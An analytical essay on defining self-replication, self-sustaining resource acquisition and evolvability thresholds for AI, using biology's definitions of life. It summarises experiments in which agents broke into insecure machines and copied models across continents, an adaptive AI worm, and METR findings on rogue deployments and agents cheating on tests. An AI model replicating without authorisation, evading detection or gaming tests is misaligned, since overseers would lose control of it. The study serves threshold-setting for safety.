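In *Origins of Life*, the physicist Freeman Dyson distinguishes reproduction from replication. A cell reproduces when it divides into two cells with roughly equal shares of its contents, while a molecule replicates when it makes a precise copy of itself. He suggested that the earliest living things could reproduce but not replicate. In an interview on Web of Stories, he described droplets in which a population of molecules reproduces approximately, and said this doesn't require a very low error rate.

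An AI system could replicate exactly by copying its weight file. It could instead compress its weights to fit a smaller machine, or train a new model to behave as it does. The result would then be more like the offspring of Dyson's droplets, which resemble their parent without being exact copies.

Hintze tried the second route with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model from Alibaba. After some extra training, the model could write out a program that trains a "child" on samples of its parent's text. The child began with random weights and learned from about two billion tokens, or fragments of text. It learned to write out the program too, and most of the versions it wrote worked, but on tests of knowledge and reasoning it recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over guessing.

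If a threshold required identical weights, evaluators could check it easily by comparing two files number by number, but changing a single number would be enough to avoid it. It is better to require a working copy, meaning one that runs and can do what the original did, including copying itself. That leaves some room for argument about how much ability a copy may lose. A threshold meant to catch growing populations should strictly require the ability to copy again but be fairly lenient about other abilities, because a compressed model that codes a little worse than its parent can still spread.

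### What an ordinary worm already does

Computer worms meet even a demanding replication condition, because their copies run and make further copies. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*).

Such a worm lacks the flexibility to get past a repaired security flaw. Requiring a replicator not to depend on other people's machines would exclude worms, but it would exclude AI agents too. Dyson observed that software without its own hardware must be a parasite, able to replicate only where it finds a host, and this is true of every AI model.

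So the replication condition can't exclude worms, and the conditions on resources and adaptation must exclude them instead. But it can require that the thing copied be an AI system with its general abilities intact. Unlike a copy of WannaCry, which can only do what WannaCry did, a copy of a capable agent can also write software, persuade people and look for a different way in when the first one fails.

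### The Palisade experiments

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an American lab, tested breaking in and copying together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Earlier experiments at Fudan University gave the system access to the second machine from the start. The Palisade researchers put an agent on one computer and had it break into another that they had deliberately left insecure, install a model and scaffold there, and start them. The agent received one prompt naming the target and no human help afterwards. A run counted as a success if the copy answered queries, whether or not it could make another copy.

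| Model | Weights it installed | Running copies, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first target | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second target | Its own | 10 of 114 (9%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third targets | Its own | 6 of 94 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) |

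Leaving out refusals is right for a test of capability, but it changes some of the figures considerably. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, and it produced a running copy in only 15 per cent of the 82. Most of the larger Qwen model's runs failed after it had broken in. On the first target, it gained full control of the machine 30 times but ended with 9 running copies.

The later targets tested whether copies could themselves replicate. The researchers saved each successful copy and started it against a new machine with a different weakness. Success rates fell at later targets, but this doesn't show that copies deteriorate, because the targets differed too. In a variant where the agent had to start the copy on its next target itself, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. The most complete demonstration used four rented machines on three continents. Starting from one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B copied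 itself from the first machine to the second, and its copies continued to the third and fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the last copy, which was ready to continue.

In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from its own machine, which nobody had suggested. A threshold should count such a copy because the download works for as long as the website is there, although Joyce's reading of "self-sustaining" might rule it out.

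### Whether installing another model is self-replication

Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers and can't read their own weights, so Air and colleagues gave them Qwen's weights to install. The researchers used these runs to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do as they catch up, which seems fair, but Opus 4.6's 81 per cent measures its skill at installing another model, not actual self-replication.

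Von Neumann's constructor can build any machine, but it reproduces itself only if its instructions describe the constructor. By that standard, Opus was building a different and less capable model, Qwen, rather than reproducing itself. The next generation therefore succeeds at Qwen's rate.

If a threshold follows this and requires a system to install its own weights, a closed model can't reach it in any test where the developer withholds the weights, however skilled the model is. But the original ARA threshold was meant to cover what happens after a theft, when a thief could give the model its weights. The Qwen runs are therefore quite good evidence of what a stolen Opus could do, though Opus would probably need much more hardware.

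A broader definition would count installing any AI model as replication. Programmers routinely ask coding agents to set up open-weight models on rented servers, and all those agents would then be replicators. But the broader definition does cover a danger that the narrow one misses. A strong model could start a population of weaker ones, and shutting down the strong model would not stop them.

The sensible compromise is to count the event as replication if the installed system can make further working copies, whichever model it is. Evaluators should then judge later generations by the installed model's success rate. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator in which Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, given an unlimited supply of targets. Sixteen rounds of growth at 81 per cent would produce about that many, so the simulator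 appears to give every descendant Opus's success rate. That assumes Opus copies itself, which nobody has tested. Palisade presents the number as an upper limit.

### Objections from security experts

Several outside experts were unimpressed. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, O'Reilly said that malware has spread copies of itself for decades, although he knew of nobody who had done it in the wild with language models. He also noted that the researchers had planted the weaknesses. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the system "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to feasibly copy itself. Experts also told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes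 across a monitored network would probably attract attention.

Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each of their targets had one easily exploited weakness and no defences, and they think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding insecure machines with suitable graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models. They reply that models are getting better at breaking in, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. As for size, Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single GPU. As for traffic, they say that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion.

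The reply about traffic is only partly convincing. A transfer of 119 gigabytes, the size of the larger Qwen model, may go unnoticed at an AI company but would look odd in a dentist's office. The ten-day figure also describes intrusions in general, few of which move so much data. "Planner" is a fair description but hardly a reassuring one, since ordinary worms lack a planner.

These objections are about how often copying would succeed elsewhere, and none of them shows that the copies failed to work. How often copying would succeed matters a great deal for the risk, but not for how the condition is worded.

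The worm that Guan and colleagues built avoids part of the size problem. It used an open-weight model that fits on one GPU, and copies on machines without a GPU sent their queries to copies that had one. The researchers released the worm 15 times in an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines with no active defences, and left it for seven days. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, and the longest line of copies reached seven generations.

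Palisade would not have counted those dependent copies, because its criterion required a model responding on the new machine. Yet these copies attacked further machines and helped the worm spread. If one GPU machine went down, they could use another, so they depended on the population rather than on any one parent. Requiring every copy to carry its own weights would exclude most of a population like this if few of its machines had GPUs.

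### Counting offspring

The success rate and the number of attempts each copy makes together give an estimate of *R*, the average number of further working copies per copy. Qwen3.6-27B had a success rate of 33 per cent. On the generous assumption that every running copy can copy itself equally well, *R* would be 0.33 if each copy made one attempt. The line would then have about a 4 per cent chance of lasting three generations and would be certain to die out eventually.

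With four independent attempts per copy, *R* is 4 × 0.33 = 1.32 and the line can grow. After ten generations there would be about 16 copies in the newest generation on average. The average hides a lot of bad luck, however. The first copy fails all four times with a probability of 0.67⁴, or 20 per cent, and later copies can fail too. To find the total chance *q* that the line dies out, note that an attempt leads nowhere if it fails, or if it succeeds and the new copy's own line dies out. All four attempts must lead nowhere, so

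*q* = (0.67 + 0.33*q*)⁴.

The smallest solution is about 0.45, so the line has about a 45 per cent chance of dying out even though *R* is above one. With three attempts, *R* is 0.99 and the line is sure to die out.

This assumes that the attempts are independent. If whatever makes one of a copy's four attempts fail also makes the others fail, each copy makes either four copies or none. *R* is still 1.32, but the chance of dying out rises to about 82 per cent.

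The same arithmetic shows why it matters which model gets installed. If every copy makes two attempts, an Opus that copied itself at 81 per cent would have an *R* of 1.62. An Opus that installed Qwen3.5-122B instead would also produce 1.62 copies on average, but each of those would make only 0.38 more, even at Qwen's best rate of 19 per cent, so replication would soon stop.

Laboratory success rates are an unreliable basis for estimating *R*. Sixteen successes in 48 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22 to 47 per cent, which puts *R* for four attempts between 0.87 and 1.9, so it is unclear whether the line would grow even under Palisade's own conditions. Elsewhere a copy would have to find its own targets, and most would be harder to enter, but it might also get many more than four attempts. A copy that nobody noticed for ten days could make about 240 attempts at an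 hour each, and with a success rate of 1 per cent it would leave 2.4 copies on average. This would require 240 suitable targets, which may be the more serious limit. A threshold that specifies a success rate without a number of attempts is therefore little help in judging whether a population can grow.

### Candidate wordings

From weakest to strongest, the condition could read:

1. **"A file was copied."** The weights reached another computer. Every backup and download meets this. In Air and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 4.5 got Qwen's weights onto the target 86 per cent of the time but ended with a running copy only 16 per cent of the time.
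2. **"A copy ran."** The model answered queries on the other computer. This is Palisade's criterion. It excludes backups but includes a model that sits there answering questions and never does anything else.
3. **"A copy ran as an agent."** The copy had its scaffold and instructions and pursued its goal without help from a person. This is close to von Neumann's "turned loose".
4. **"A copy made a further working copy."** The process repeated itself at least once.

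The fourth wording is the best basis for a threshold because it catches a fault that the others miss. A parent that failed to pass on its instructions would leave a copy that ran well but had no descendants. Hintze saw something similar in a population of tiny self-replicating models. When he selected parents by how few resources they used to replicate, a mutant that barely trained its offspring filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in one generation. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

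Requiring a second generation also makes testing harder. If a system makes a running copy in a third of its attempts and its copies do equally well, only about one attempt in nine will lead to a second generation, so evaluators need more runs to see it happen. Strictly, no test is long enough, because a working copy must itself be able to make working copies, and checking the last generation always requires another. Two generations are a practical place to stop, because the first shows that the system can make a copy and the second shows that the copy had everything it needed to repeat the process.

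A fuller version might read: "Without human help, the system sets up itself or another AI system on a computer where neither was running, and the new copy makes a further working copy, relying on other copies if necessary but not on people." This definition would count Qwen3.6-27B's replication across three continents and the worm's dependent copies. It would count Opus installing Qwen only if that Qwen then made another working copy. It would not count a coding agent that installs a model for a customer and stops there.

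## Defining resource acquisition: what counts as self-sustaining

A copy that can make more copies still needs a computer, and someone has to keep paying for that computer. The condition on resource acquisition therefore has to specify how much a system can rely on other people and still count as self-sustaining. The NASA panel faced the same question when it included "self-sustaining" in its working definition of life.

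### Eating without a keeper

No organism is literally self-sustaining, so the panel, according to Benner, meant to exclude only life that needs "a gardener or a keeper" to feed it.

A system can receive help without needing it. A keeper feeds a wolf in a zoo, but the wolf doesn't need the keeper if it could hunt after escaping. Watching the wolf in its cage for a year wouldn't show whether it could. Similarly, a developer paying for an AI agent's servers doesn't show that the agent couldn't pay for them itself.

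Taken literally, Benner's reading counts a flu virus as self-sustaining because nobody deliberately feeds it. Joyce's reading, which is about information, excludes it. *Viruses in astrobiology* adds that viruses can't use outside matter and energy to build internal order as living things do, though some scientists count them as life anyway because they reproduce and evolve. Mariscal writes in the encyclopedia entry *Life* that the NASA working definition might include viruses and exclude mules. So people who accept the same wording disagree about viruses, one of the most familiar borderline cases.

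Joyce handles the virus by counting its host cell as part of the system. He told Mullen that the two together contain all the information they need to evolve, so the pair meets the definition. Researchers can also evolve RNA in a test tube, using proteins to copy it. Joyce doesn't count this RNA as alive, because the proteins evolved elsewhere and can't evolve in the tube, so they give the RNA "information for free". He compares such outside help to a puppeteer working offstage, and says that if the puppeteer is counted as part of the system, the puppeteer must be evolving too.

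Parasites made of cells are harder to dismiss, because few people doubt that they are alive. *Two novel Patescibacteria* describes two bacteria found with microalgae. Both lack a complete set of genes for making ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and have no pathways for making amino acids. The researchers infer that both must live off another organism, probably a neighbouring bacterium. *Horizontal gene transfer and gene loss drove the divergent evolution* compares 276 genomes of Micrarchaeota, a group of microbes that mostly can't make their own membranes, and finds that some depend on hosts less than others do.

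One response is to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. *The Multiple Paths to Multiple Life* measures it by how much information a system carries from its past into its future independently of its environment. This measure might suit a theory of life, but it would be very hard to calculate for an AI agent that can look up almost anything on the internet.

Domesticated species cause a different problem. The kernels of modern maize stay on the cob, wrapped in a husk, so the plant relies on people to sow them. Maize is therefore not self-sustaining under the keeper reading, yet it is plainly alive, and it has become one of the most abundant plants on Earth because people want to keep growing it.

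But farmers could stop planting maize, and this part of the keeper reading is worth applying to AI. For a threshold, a keeper is someone who could end the system by withdrawing support. An agent with a thousand customers depends on people, but no single customer can stop it by leaving. An agent whose developer pays all its bills has a keeper, at least until it can find another source of money.

### Autopoiesis and autonomy

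A rival tradition starts with how an organism maintains itself and puts evolution second. In 1973 the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that a living thing is an autopoietic, or self-producing, system. It is a network of processes whose products keep regenerating the network and mark it off from its surroundings. A cell, for example, makes the enzymes that run its chemistry, including the reactions that make enzymes, and it makes the membrane that encloses it. Such a system has to make its own machinery, but Stepney points out that it may still use materials and energy from outside.

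In *A Universal Definition of Life*, Ruiz-Mirazo, Peretó and Moreno (2004) argue that the autopoietic definition of life neglects how a system physically obtains and uses energy, and doesn't require a genetic mechanism that would let the system evolve. They propose defining a living being as an autonomous system capable of open-ended evolution.

A living cell is autonomous in their sense because it makes the membrane and catalysts that control what flows through it, and uses reactions that release energy to drive others that consume it. A shallow pan of oil heated from below lacks this autonomy. The oil can form a regular pattern of circulation that helps to keep itself going, but whoever controls the flame controls the flow of energy. Their 2010 paper, *Defining Life or Bringing Biology to Life*, divides autonomy into two parts: a system constructs itself, and it acts on its surroundings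 in ways that keep it going. They consider this stricter than "self-sustaining" in the NASA working definition. By their account a virus isn't living but a mule is, because the mule has all the molecular machinery for evolution even though it can't breed.

No AI system comes close to the first part, since none makes its own chips or generates its own electricity. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues suspect that self-construction may be impossible outside chemistry. Stepney reports that the theorist Robert Rosen went further, arguing that software can't be alive at all because the reason each part of a machine is there lies outside the machine.

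A threshold that required self-construction would be useless, because no AI system would reach it for a long time, however much harm it could do. Malaria parasites can't live without their hosts, yet they kill hundreds of thousands of people a year. But the second part of autonomy, acting to keep oneself going, carries over well. An agent that notices its rent is due, finds paid work and pays the bill meets this condition. If its developer's billing system pays automatically, the agent is more like the pattern in the oil.

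### Liu's attempt at an exact definition

Liu (2020), in *On the definition of a self-sustaining chemical reaction system*, observes that scientists use "self-sustaining" in two senses. Some mean that nobody has to intervene, as Benner does, and others mean that the system regenerates its own parts. Liu proposes a test that doesn't require knowing every reaction inside the system. It uses a stirred tank into which a fixed mixture flows, while liquid leaves at a rate that keeps the tank full. Experimenters run it twice with the same inflow:

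1. They start the tank with some of the system's own molecules as a seed. Once everything has settled down, what flows out must still differ from what flows in, which shows that reactions are continuing.
2. They start the tank with solvent only. This time the outflow must end up identical to the inflow, which shows that nothing happens without the seed.

The system is self-sustaining if its settled outflow differs in composition from its inflow when the seed is present, but has the same composition as the inflow when the seed is absent.

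Liu illustrates this with a simplified model of a reaction that builds sugars from formaldehyde. A two-carbon sugar picks up one formaldehyde molecule and then another, and the resulting four-carbon sugar splits into two molecules of the original sugar. In the simulation, a fifth of the inflow was formaldehyde and the rest was solvent. With a seed, the tank settled at less than 1 per cent formaldehyde and about 8 per cent sugars, but without one the formaldehyde flowed through.

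The second run excludes reactions that the inflow would start by itself. Carbon and oxygen will burn without a molecular seed if they are hot enough, so a carbon fire isn't self-sustaining in Liu's sense. A hydrogen fire is, because it needs a few loose atoms or molecular fragments to start and then produces more of them. Liu admits that this test doesn't distinguish life from a hydrogen fire. David Baum, who reviewed the paper, called the mathematics clunky and the discussion of fire shallow, but liked the central idea. He suggested a plainer version, in which a set of chemicals, given specified food, keeps making more of its members if and only if at least one member is present at the start.

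The definition's most useful feature for AI is that whether a system qualifies always depends on a particular inflow and seed. If the tank receives one of the sugars instead of formaldehyde, the same network stops. Likewise, we can judge whether an AI agent is self-sustaining only if we specify what is available to it and what it starts with. The inflow might be computers for rent at a stated price, paid work open to anonymous bidders and free software. The seed might be the weights, the scaffold and $480.

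Liu's requirement to wait until the tank has settled applies here too. An agent that costs $48 a day to run can last ten days on $480 without earning anything, so a one-week test couldn't distinguish an agent that supports itself from one that is spending its starting money. Evaluators can also adapt the run without a seed by replacing the agent with a trivial program and checking that it runs out of money. If their simulated customers pay for whatever anyone submits, the trivial program will make money too.

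Even a careful test can misjudge an agent's inflow of resources if it leaves out competitors. Benner notes that in thirty years of synthetic biology, partly synthetic microbes had never survived well against wild ones. Similarly, an agent that is the only bidder for work in a test might earn very little in a market where it competes with people and other AI agents.

### Which kinds of dependence to allow

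Every AI system uses hardware, power and networks that people built, so a threshold must specify which kinds of dependence are acceptable. A workable rule is to allow support that the system obtains for itself and could replace if lost.

| The system relies on | Does it count as self-sustaining? |
|---|---|
| Rented computing | Yes, if it finds the money and could move to another provider |
| Stolen computing | Yes, if it can find other machines when the owners remove it |
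| Money supplied at the start | Yes, if it is still running after that money would have run out |
| Free trials of cloud services | Yes, if it can keep finding new ones |
| A human accomplice | Only if it recruited the person and could recruit another |
| Its developer's paid account | No, unless it could keep going after the developer closed the account |

The definition of self-sustaining should allow stolen computing, even though most people wouldn't call a system that steals self-supporting. Excluding it would leave out the worm that Guan and colleagues built, which paid for nothing, and any system that spread through household devices without their owners' consent.

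Accomplices are the hardest case. A person who restarts the agent whenever it crashes is a keeper, while a freelancer whom the agent pays to pass an identity check is more like food. A devoted user whom the agent has persuaded to pay for its servers falls between the two. One contributor to *AI 2027 rogue replication timeline*, a forum discussion of a fictional scenario, guessed that rogue AIs would put a notable share of their early effort into building "powerbases of humans". Under the rule above, such supporters are a resource if the agent can replace those who leave. A sole patron whom the agent could never replace is a keeper, even if the agent persuaded them to help.

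A criminal gang and the AI agents it runs for profit resemble Joyce's virus and host, because together they can keep going but the agents alone can't. This arrangement may be very dangerous, but the police can stop the agents by arresting the gang. Developers usually treat it as misuse, and a replication threshold needn't cover it.

It also matters whether each copy has to support itself or only the population as a whole. *The essence of life* applies "self-sustaining" to individuals and evolution to lineages. For AI, the population is the better unit because copies can share money. A copy that spends all its time looking for new machines may earn nothing but still be useful enough for the others to pay its rent.

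The condition could then read: "The system, or a population of its copies, obtains enough money or computing power to keep running after its initial supplies would have run out, and no single person or organisation could stop it by withdrawing support."

### Break-even and doubling time

Keeping going is not the same as growing. The following figures are illustrative and don't come from any measurement. Suppose a copy costs $48 a day to run, which is $2 an hour, and earns $60 a day. Setting up a new copy costs $120. Each copy then has $12 a day left over, which pays for a tenth of a new copy, so the daily growth rate is

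(60 − 48) / 120 = 0.10, or 10 per cent.

The doubling time is ln 2 / ln 1.10, a little over seven days.

This assumes that the copies pool their savings. If each one saves separately, it takes ten days to save $120, and the population doubles every ten days instead. In a month, 100 copies grow to about 1,700 with pooling and 800 without. Growth is slower without pooling because each copy's money sits unused until it has enough for a whole new copy.

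The result is very sensitive to earnings, because the surplus is a small difference between two larger numbers.

| Earnings per copy per day | Surplus or shortfall | What happens to the population |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | +$12 | Grows 10% a day and doubles in about 7 days |
| $54 | +$6 | Grows 5% a day and doubles in about 14 days |
| $48 | $0 | Keeps running but can't replace any copy it loses |
| $42 | −$6 | Shrinks 12.5% a day once its savings are gone |

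A 10 per cent fall in earnings halves the growth rate, and a 20 per cent fall stops growth. Evaluators who could measure an agent's earnings only to within 25 per cent couldn't tell which row it belonged in.

The growth formula doesn't work for the last row, because closing a copy doesn't refund the $120 it cost to set up. With earnings of $42, the formula wrongly gives a decline of 5 per cent a day. Without savings, each day's earnings cover only 42/48, or 87.5 per cent, of the next day's running costs, so a population of 1,000 would halve in about five days and fall to about 18 in a month. With $120 in reserve per copy, the whole population could first run at a loss for 20 days, and it would look stable to an observer until the money ran out.

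Shutdowns can make a population shrink even if every copy makes money while it runs. A copy with a surplus of $12 a day needs ten days to pay for one successor. If defenders remove copies after eight days on average, each copy leaves an average of only 0.8 successors, so *R* is below one and the population declines.

Growth can also reduce what each copy earns, because copies compete for work. If all the work they can find is worth $480,000 a day, the population can't stay above 10,000 copies, since at that size each earns exactly its running cost of $48 a day. The doubling time describes early growth and isn't enough to predict how large the population will get.

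A copy running on stolen computing pays no rent or set-up costs, so it has no break-even point. Its growth depends instead on how many machines it can enter and how long it can use them before their owners notice. A condition based only on profit would miss this case.

### Rogue replication and METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, set out a threat model called "rogue replication" in November 2024. In it, AI agents that nobody controls acquire money and computing power and use them to build a large population.

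The size a rogue population can reach depends partly on the hardware each copy needs. In *AI 2027 rogue replication timeline*, one participant first expected bigger effects, but concluded that a model at roughly human level on many tasks would be too big for the rogue population to exceed a few million instances. This is a guess about a fictional model. Sellers could also check more carefully who buys or rents GPUs, which would keep a rogue population small even if it had plenty of money. A population that can cover its costs may still need further abilities to do great damage.

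METR's work has since broadened. Its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, states the aim of producing the first comprehensive assessment of near-term risk from loss of control across the whole industry. METR's capabilities research covers both autonomy and the automation of AI research, and METR is trying to establish how benchmark scores relate to what systems can do in the real world. That relation matters here because a 20 per cent error in estimated earnings can change a forecast from rapid growth to none.

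In 2026 METR examined whether AI systems could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, which are unauthorised copies running on a company's own computers. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that a model might try to get the extra computing power because developers train models to convince people that they have solved problems, by whatever means they can find. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests.

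A rogue deployment would pay no rent, so the break-even calculation doesn't apply to it. It would also fail the condition proposed above, because the developer could stop it by switching off its own servers. But the developer can do that only if it knows the copy is there. Developers therefore need a separate rule for unauthorised copies on their own machines, whether or not those copies could support themselves elsewhere.

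## Defining adaptation: what counts as being able to evolve

A population of copies that covers its costs today can still die out next month if cloud providers start checking customers' identities. Whether it survives depends on whether it can adapt. In ARA, adaptation means a single agent solving a new problem, while in the NASA working definition of life it means a population changing over generations. Anyone setting a threshold has to specify which kind of adaptation it requires.

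### What Darwinian evolution requires

In *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life*, Chodasewicz (2013) takes the conditions for evolution from John Maynard Smith. The members of a population must vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, and some of the variation must affect their chances of surviving and reproducing.

Suppose a population starts with 1,000 AI copies. Ten of them have found a better way to set themselves up on new machines and leave an average of 1.5 further copies each, while the other 990 leave 1.2. If offspring keep their parents' method, then after 21 generations the newest generation contains about 50,000 descendants of the ten and about 46,000 descendants of the rest. The better method has spread from 1 per cent of the population to just over half. If the ten couldn't pass their method on, their offspring would leave only 1.2 copies each, and the method wouldn't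 spread. If all 1,000 had used the same method from the start, there would have been no difference for selection to act on.

Copies of an AI agent are unlikely to differ by accident. Cells make occasional mistakes when they copy DNA, but computers copy files almost perfectly, and software can detect a faulty copy and make another. Most differences would therefore come from deliberate changes, such as an agent editing its scaffold, compressing its weights to fit a smaller machine or leaving notes for its successors.

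A population can meet all the conditions and still do badly. The population of tiny models that died out in Hintze's experiment had met them all, but it evolved without adapting in any useful sense.

### Mules and the level at which evolution happens

Critics of definitions of life that mention evolution often cite mules, which are plainly alive but can't breed. As Chodasewicz presents their argument, these definitions require living things to be capable of evolving, and evolution requires reproduction. This leads to the absurd conclusion that mules aren't alive.

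Bernard Korzeniewski replies that mules are defective living things, like a television that does everything except show a picture. Chodasewicz dislikes this because it means the definition has exceptions. Tibor Gánti proposed instead that living things must meet some criteria at every moment, such as having a metabolism, while reproduction and evolution are "potential" criteria that only the living world as a whole must meet to last. Chodasewicz objects that evolution has no known mechanism for giving organisms a feature because the biosphere will need it later.

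Chodasewicz's own answer replaces the mule with an ordinary animal that dies before breeding. Nobody would say that this animal had never been alive, and natural selection depends on some organisms leaving fewer offspring than others, or none. The critics apply "capable of evolving" to an individual, but only populations evolve. A mule belongs to an evolving population because it shares its genes with relatives that can breed. Chodasewicz therefore defines a living individual as something that sustains itself and belongs to a set capable of Darwinian evolution.

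This applies to AI up to a point. An agent in a test environment that blocks all copying resembles a mule, and its lack of offspring is no evidence about what the same weights and scaffold could do elsewhere. But shared weights can't make an agent part of a replicating population the way shared genes do for the mule. If one copy of a popular open-weight model began to spread by itself, every homework helper built on that model would share its weights, and nobody would want to count them all. Chodasewicz faces a similar problem with things that living populations produce, such as excrement, and excludes them by requiring each individual to sustain itself. For AI, it makes more sense to count only the copies that help to produce or support further copies. This rule includes the dependent copies in Guan and colleagues' worm and excludes the homework helpers.

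### How long an observer would have to wait

Applying a definition of life that mentions evolution seems to require watching for evolution. Cleland and Chyba discuss the objection that nobody can say how long to wait. Pier Luigi Luisi adds that an astronaut who found a single organism couldn't apply the definition, because one organism isn't a population. Chodasewicz also answers Luisi.

Chodasewicz thinks both problems are technical. Microbes are the most likely form of alien life, and they reproduce quickly enough for scientists to observe natural selection. Scientists are also unlikely to find just one microbe. Even in Arctic sea ice, they have grown colonies and counted more than 46,000 cold-tolerant bacteria per millilitre.

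For organisms that breed slowly, scientists could look for a structure that makes evolution possible, such as Benner's repeating charge. Each phosphate group in DNA's backbone carries a negative charge, and together these charges largely determine how the molecule behaves, whatever its sequence. They keep it dissolved in water and stop it from folding up, so it can serve as a template. They also push the two strands' backbones apart, so the strands meet at the bases, which carry the information. Chodasewicz thinks this criterion is too closely tied to the chemistry of life on Earth and would rather watch evolution happen, though he sees no reason not to use both methods.

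These replies are less helpful for AI than they seem. Evaluators usually have only one specimen, the agent they are testing. Benner's test is informative in chemistry because only a few known structures would pass it, but any computer file would pass, since a file copies equally well whether it contains a shopping list or a plan for getting around a new security check. If evaluators looked only for a part of the system that could change without disrupting copying, every agent with a notes file would qualify. They also need to know whether the file's contents affect how well the agent's successors do.

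### Acquired traits and Joyce's count of information

An agent that writes down what it has learned and gives the notes to its copy passes on an acquired trait. Biologists associate this kind of inheritance with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck and contrast it with Darwin's theory, so AI might seem to fall outside a definition that requires Darwinian evolution.

Chodasewicz considers a similar problem in the history of life. Many scientists think that life on Earth went through an early stage in which RNA served as both genes and enzymes. Cleland and Chyba see such organisms as a problem for the Darwinian definition, because they may have evolved partly in some other way. Chodasewicz replies that Lamarckian inheritance adds to natural selection rather than replacing it. Organisms that pass on acquired traits still differ in how many offspring they leave, and selection acts on that difference. He would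 treat learning and the inheritance of acquired traits as optional and leave them out of the definition.

A threshold for AI should allow acquired traits to count. File copying produces few random errors, so most of the useful differences between copies would come from what agents had learned or deliberately changed.

In his 2012 essay *Bit by Bit*, Joyce proposed measuring such gains by asking how many bits of heritable information a system contains and where they came from. He thought a genetic system that contains more bits than it needed to start operating might reasonably count as a new form of life.

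A rough version of this count is easy to do for an AI agent. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 128 billion bits, all of which came from its developer. A thousand words of the agent's own notes add about 50,000 bits as plain text, less than a millionth as much. Those notes might still satisfy a literal reading of Joyce's rule, since the system now contains more bits than it started with. But a thousand words of nonsense would add just as many. Asking where the information came from is more useful than counting it, because it separates what a lineage has worked out for itself from what its developer supplied.

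### Anthropic's experiments with small models

On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of the AI company Anthropic published a study relevant to both kinds of adaptation. It combines several experiments in which different models did different jobs.

| Experiment | Models involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5-9B installed Llama3.1-8B | Worked on 8 of 9 hardware types |
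| Spreading through a simulated network of eight devices | GLM-5.2 installed Llama3.1-8B | Reached all eight in 4 of 5 trials, and seven in the other |
| Passing notes from one attempt to the next | Qwen3.5-9B, over six generations | Success rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% |
| Running a model on 15 television boxes | Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters | 0.39 tokens per second |

The hardware experiment tested whether a single agent could handle unfamiliar systems. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, the machines included a Mac, a small circuit board and a computer with a powerful graphics card. The agent had to read each machine's error messages and write its own scripts to install what was missing. An ordinary worm would have failed on any system its author hadn't planned for, so the agent's success on eight out of nine machines is good evidence that it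 differs from a worm in this respect.

For the network experiment, the researchers set up eight cloud machines behind a firewall to behave like Android devices, and put the copying program on one of them. The agent had to find the other machines, transfer the files, get a model running on each and continue from there. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle.

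The model that GLM-5.2 copied, however, was Llama3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) also describes GLM-5.2 copying Llama. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that GLM-5.2 was too big for the simulated devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server. The Llama copies didn't direct the making of further copies, and switching off the server would have stopped the spread. The experiment therefore doesn't meet a replication condition that requires each new copy to be able to make another. The Palisade run in which Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across three continents is better evidence of that ability.

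The television boxes were a separate test of whether cheap devices could run a fairly capable model at all. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little to hold all of Google's Gemma 4, so the researchers split the model across 15 boxes without an agent's help. The model ran, but at 0.39 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes.

A smaller model would fit on a single device but would be much less capable. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting a Google model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap home computer, also with 4 gigabytes of memory, and giving the model a list of three devices it was allowed to control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist.

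Even a very large number of boxes would produce little output. 华尔街见闻 reports a calculation based on Kimwolf, a network of more than 2 million hijacked devices. In groups of 15, the devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model and produce about 80,000 tokens per second, roughly as many as 40 high-end data-centre chips. At the speed the researchers measured, the total would be closer to 52,000 tokens per second.

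Slow hardware also lengthens each generation. Red Code estimates that preparing devices takes 28 to 51 hours when Qwen3.5-9B does it and 71 to 150 hours when Gemma does. If each of those periods is one generation, the 21 generations in the earlier example would take between three and a half weeks and more than four months. By then the population would be about 95 times its original size. A developer who waited to see a better method take over before calling the system adaptive would act far too late.

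### The year-end projection and the critics

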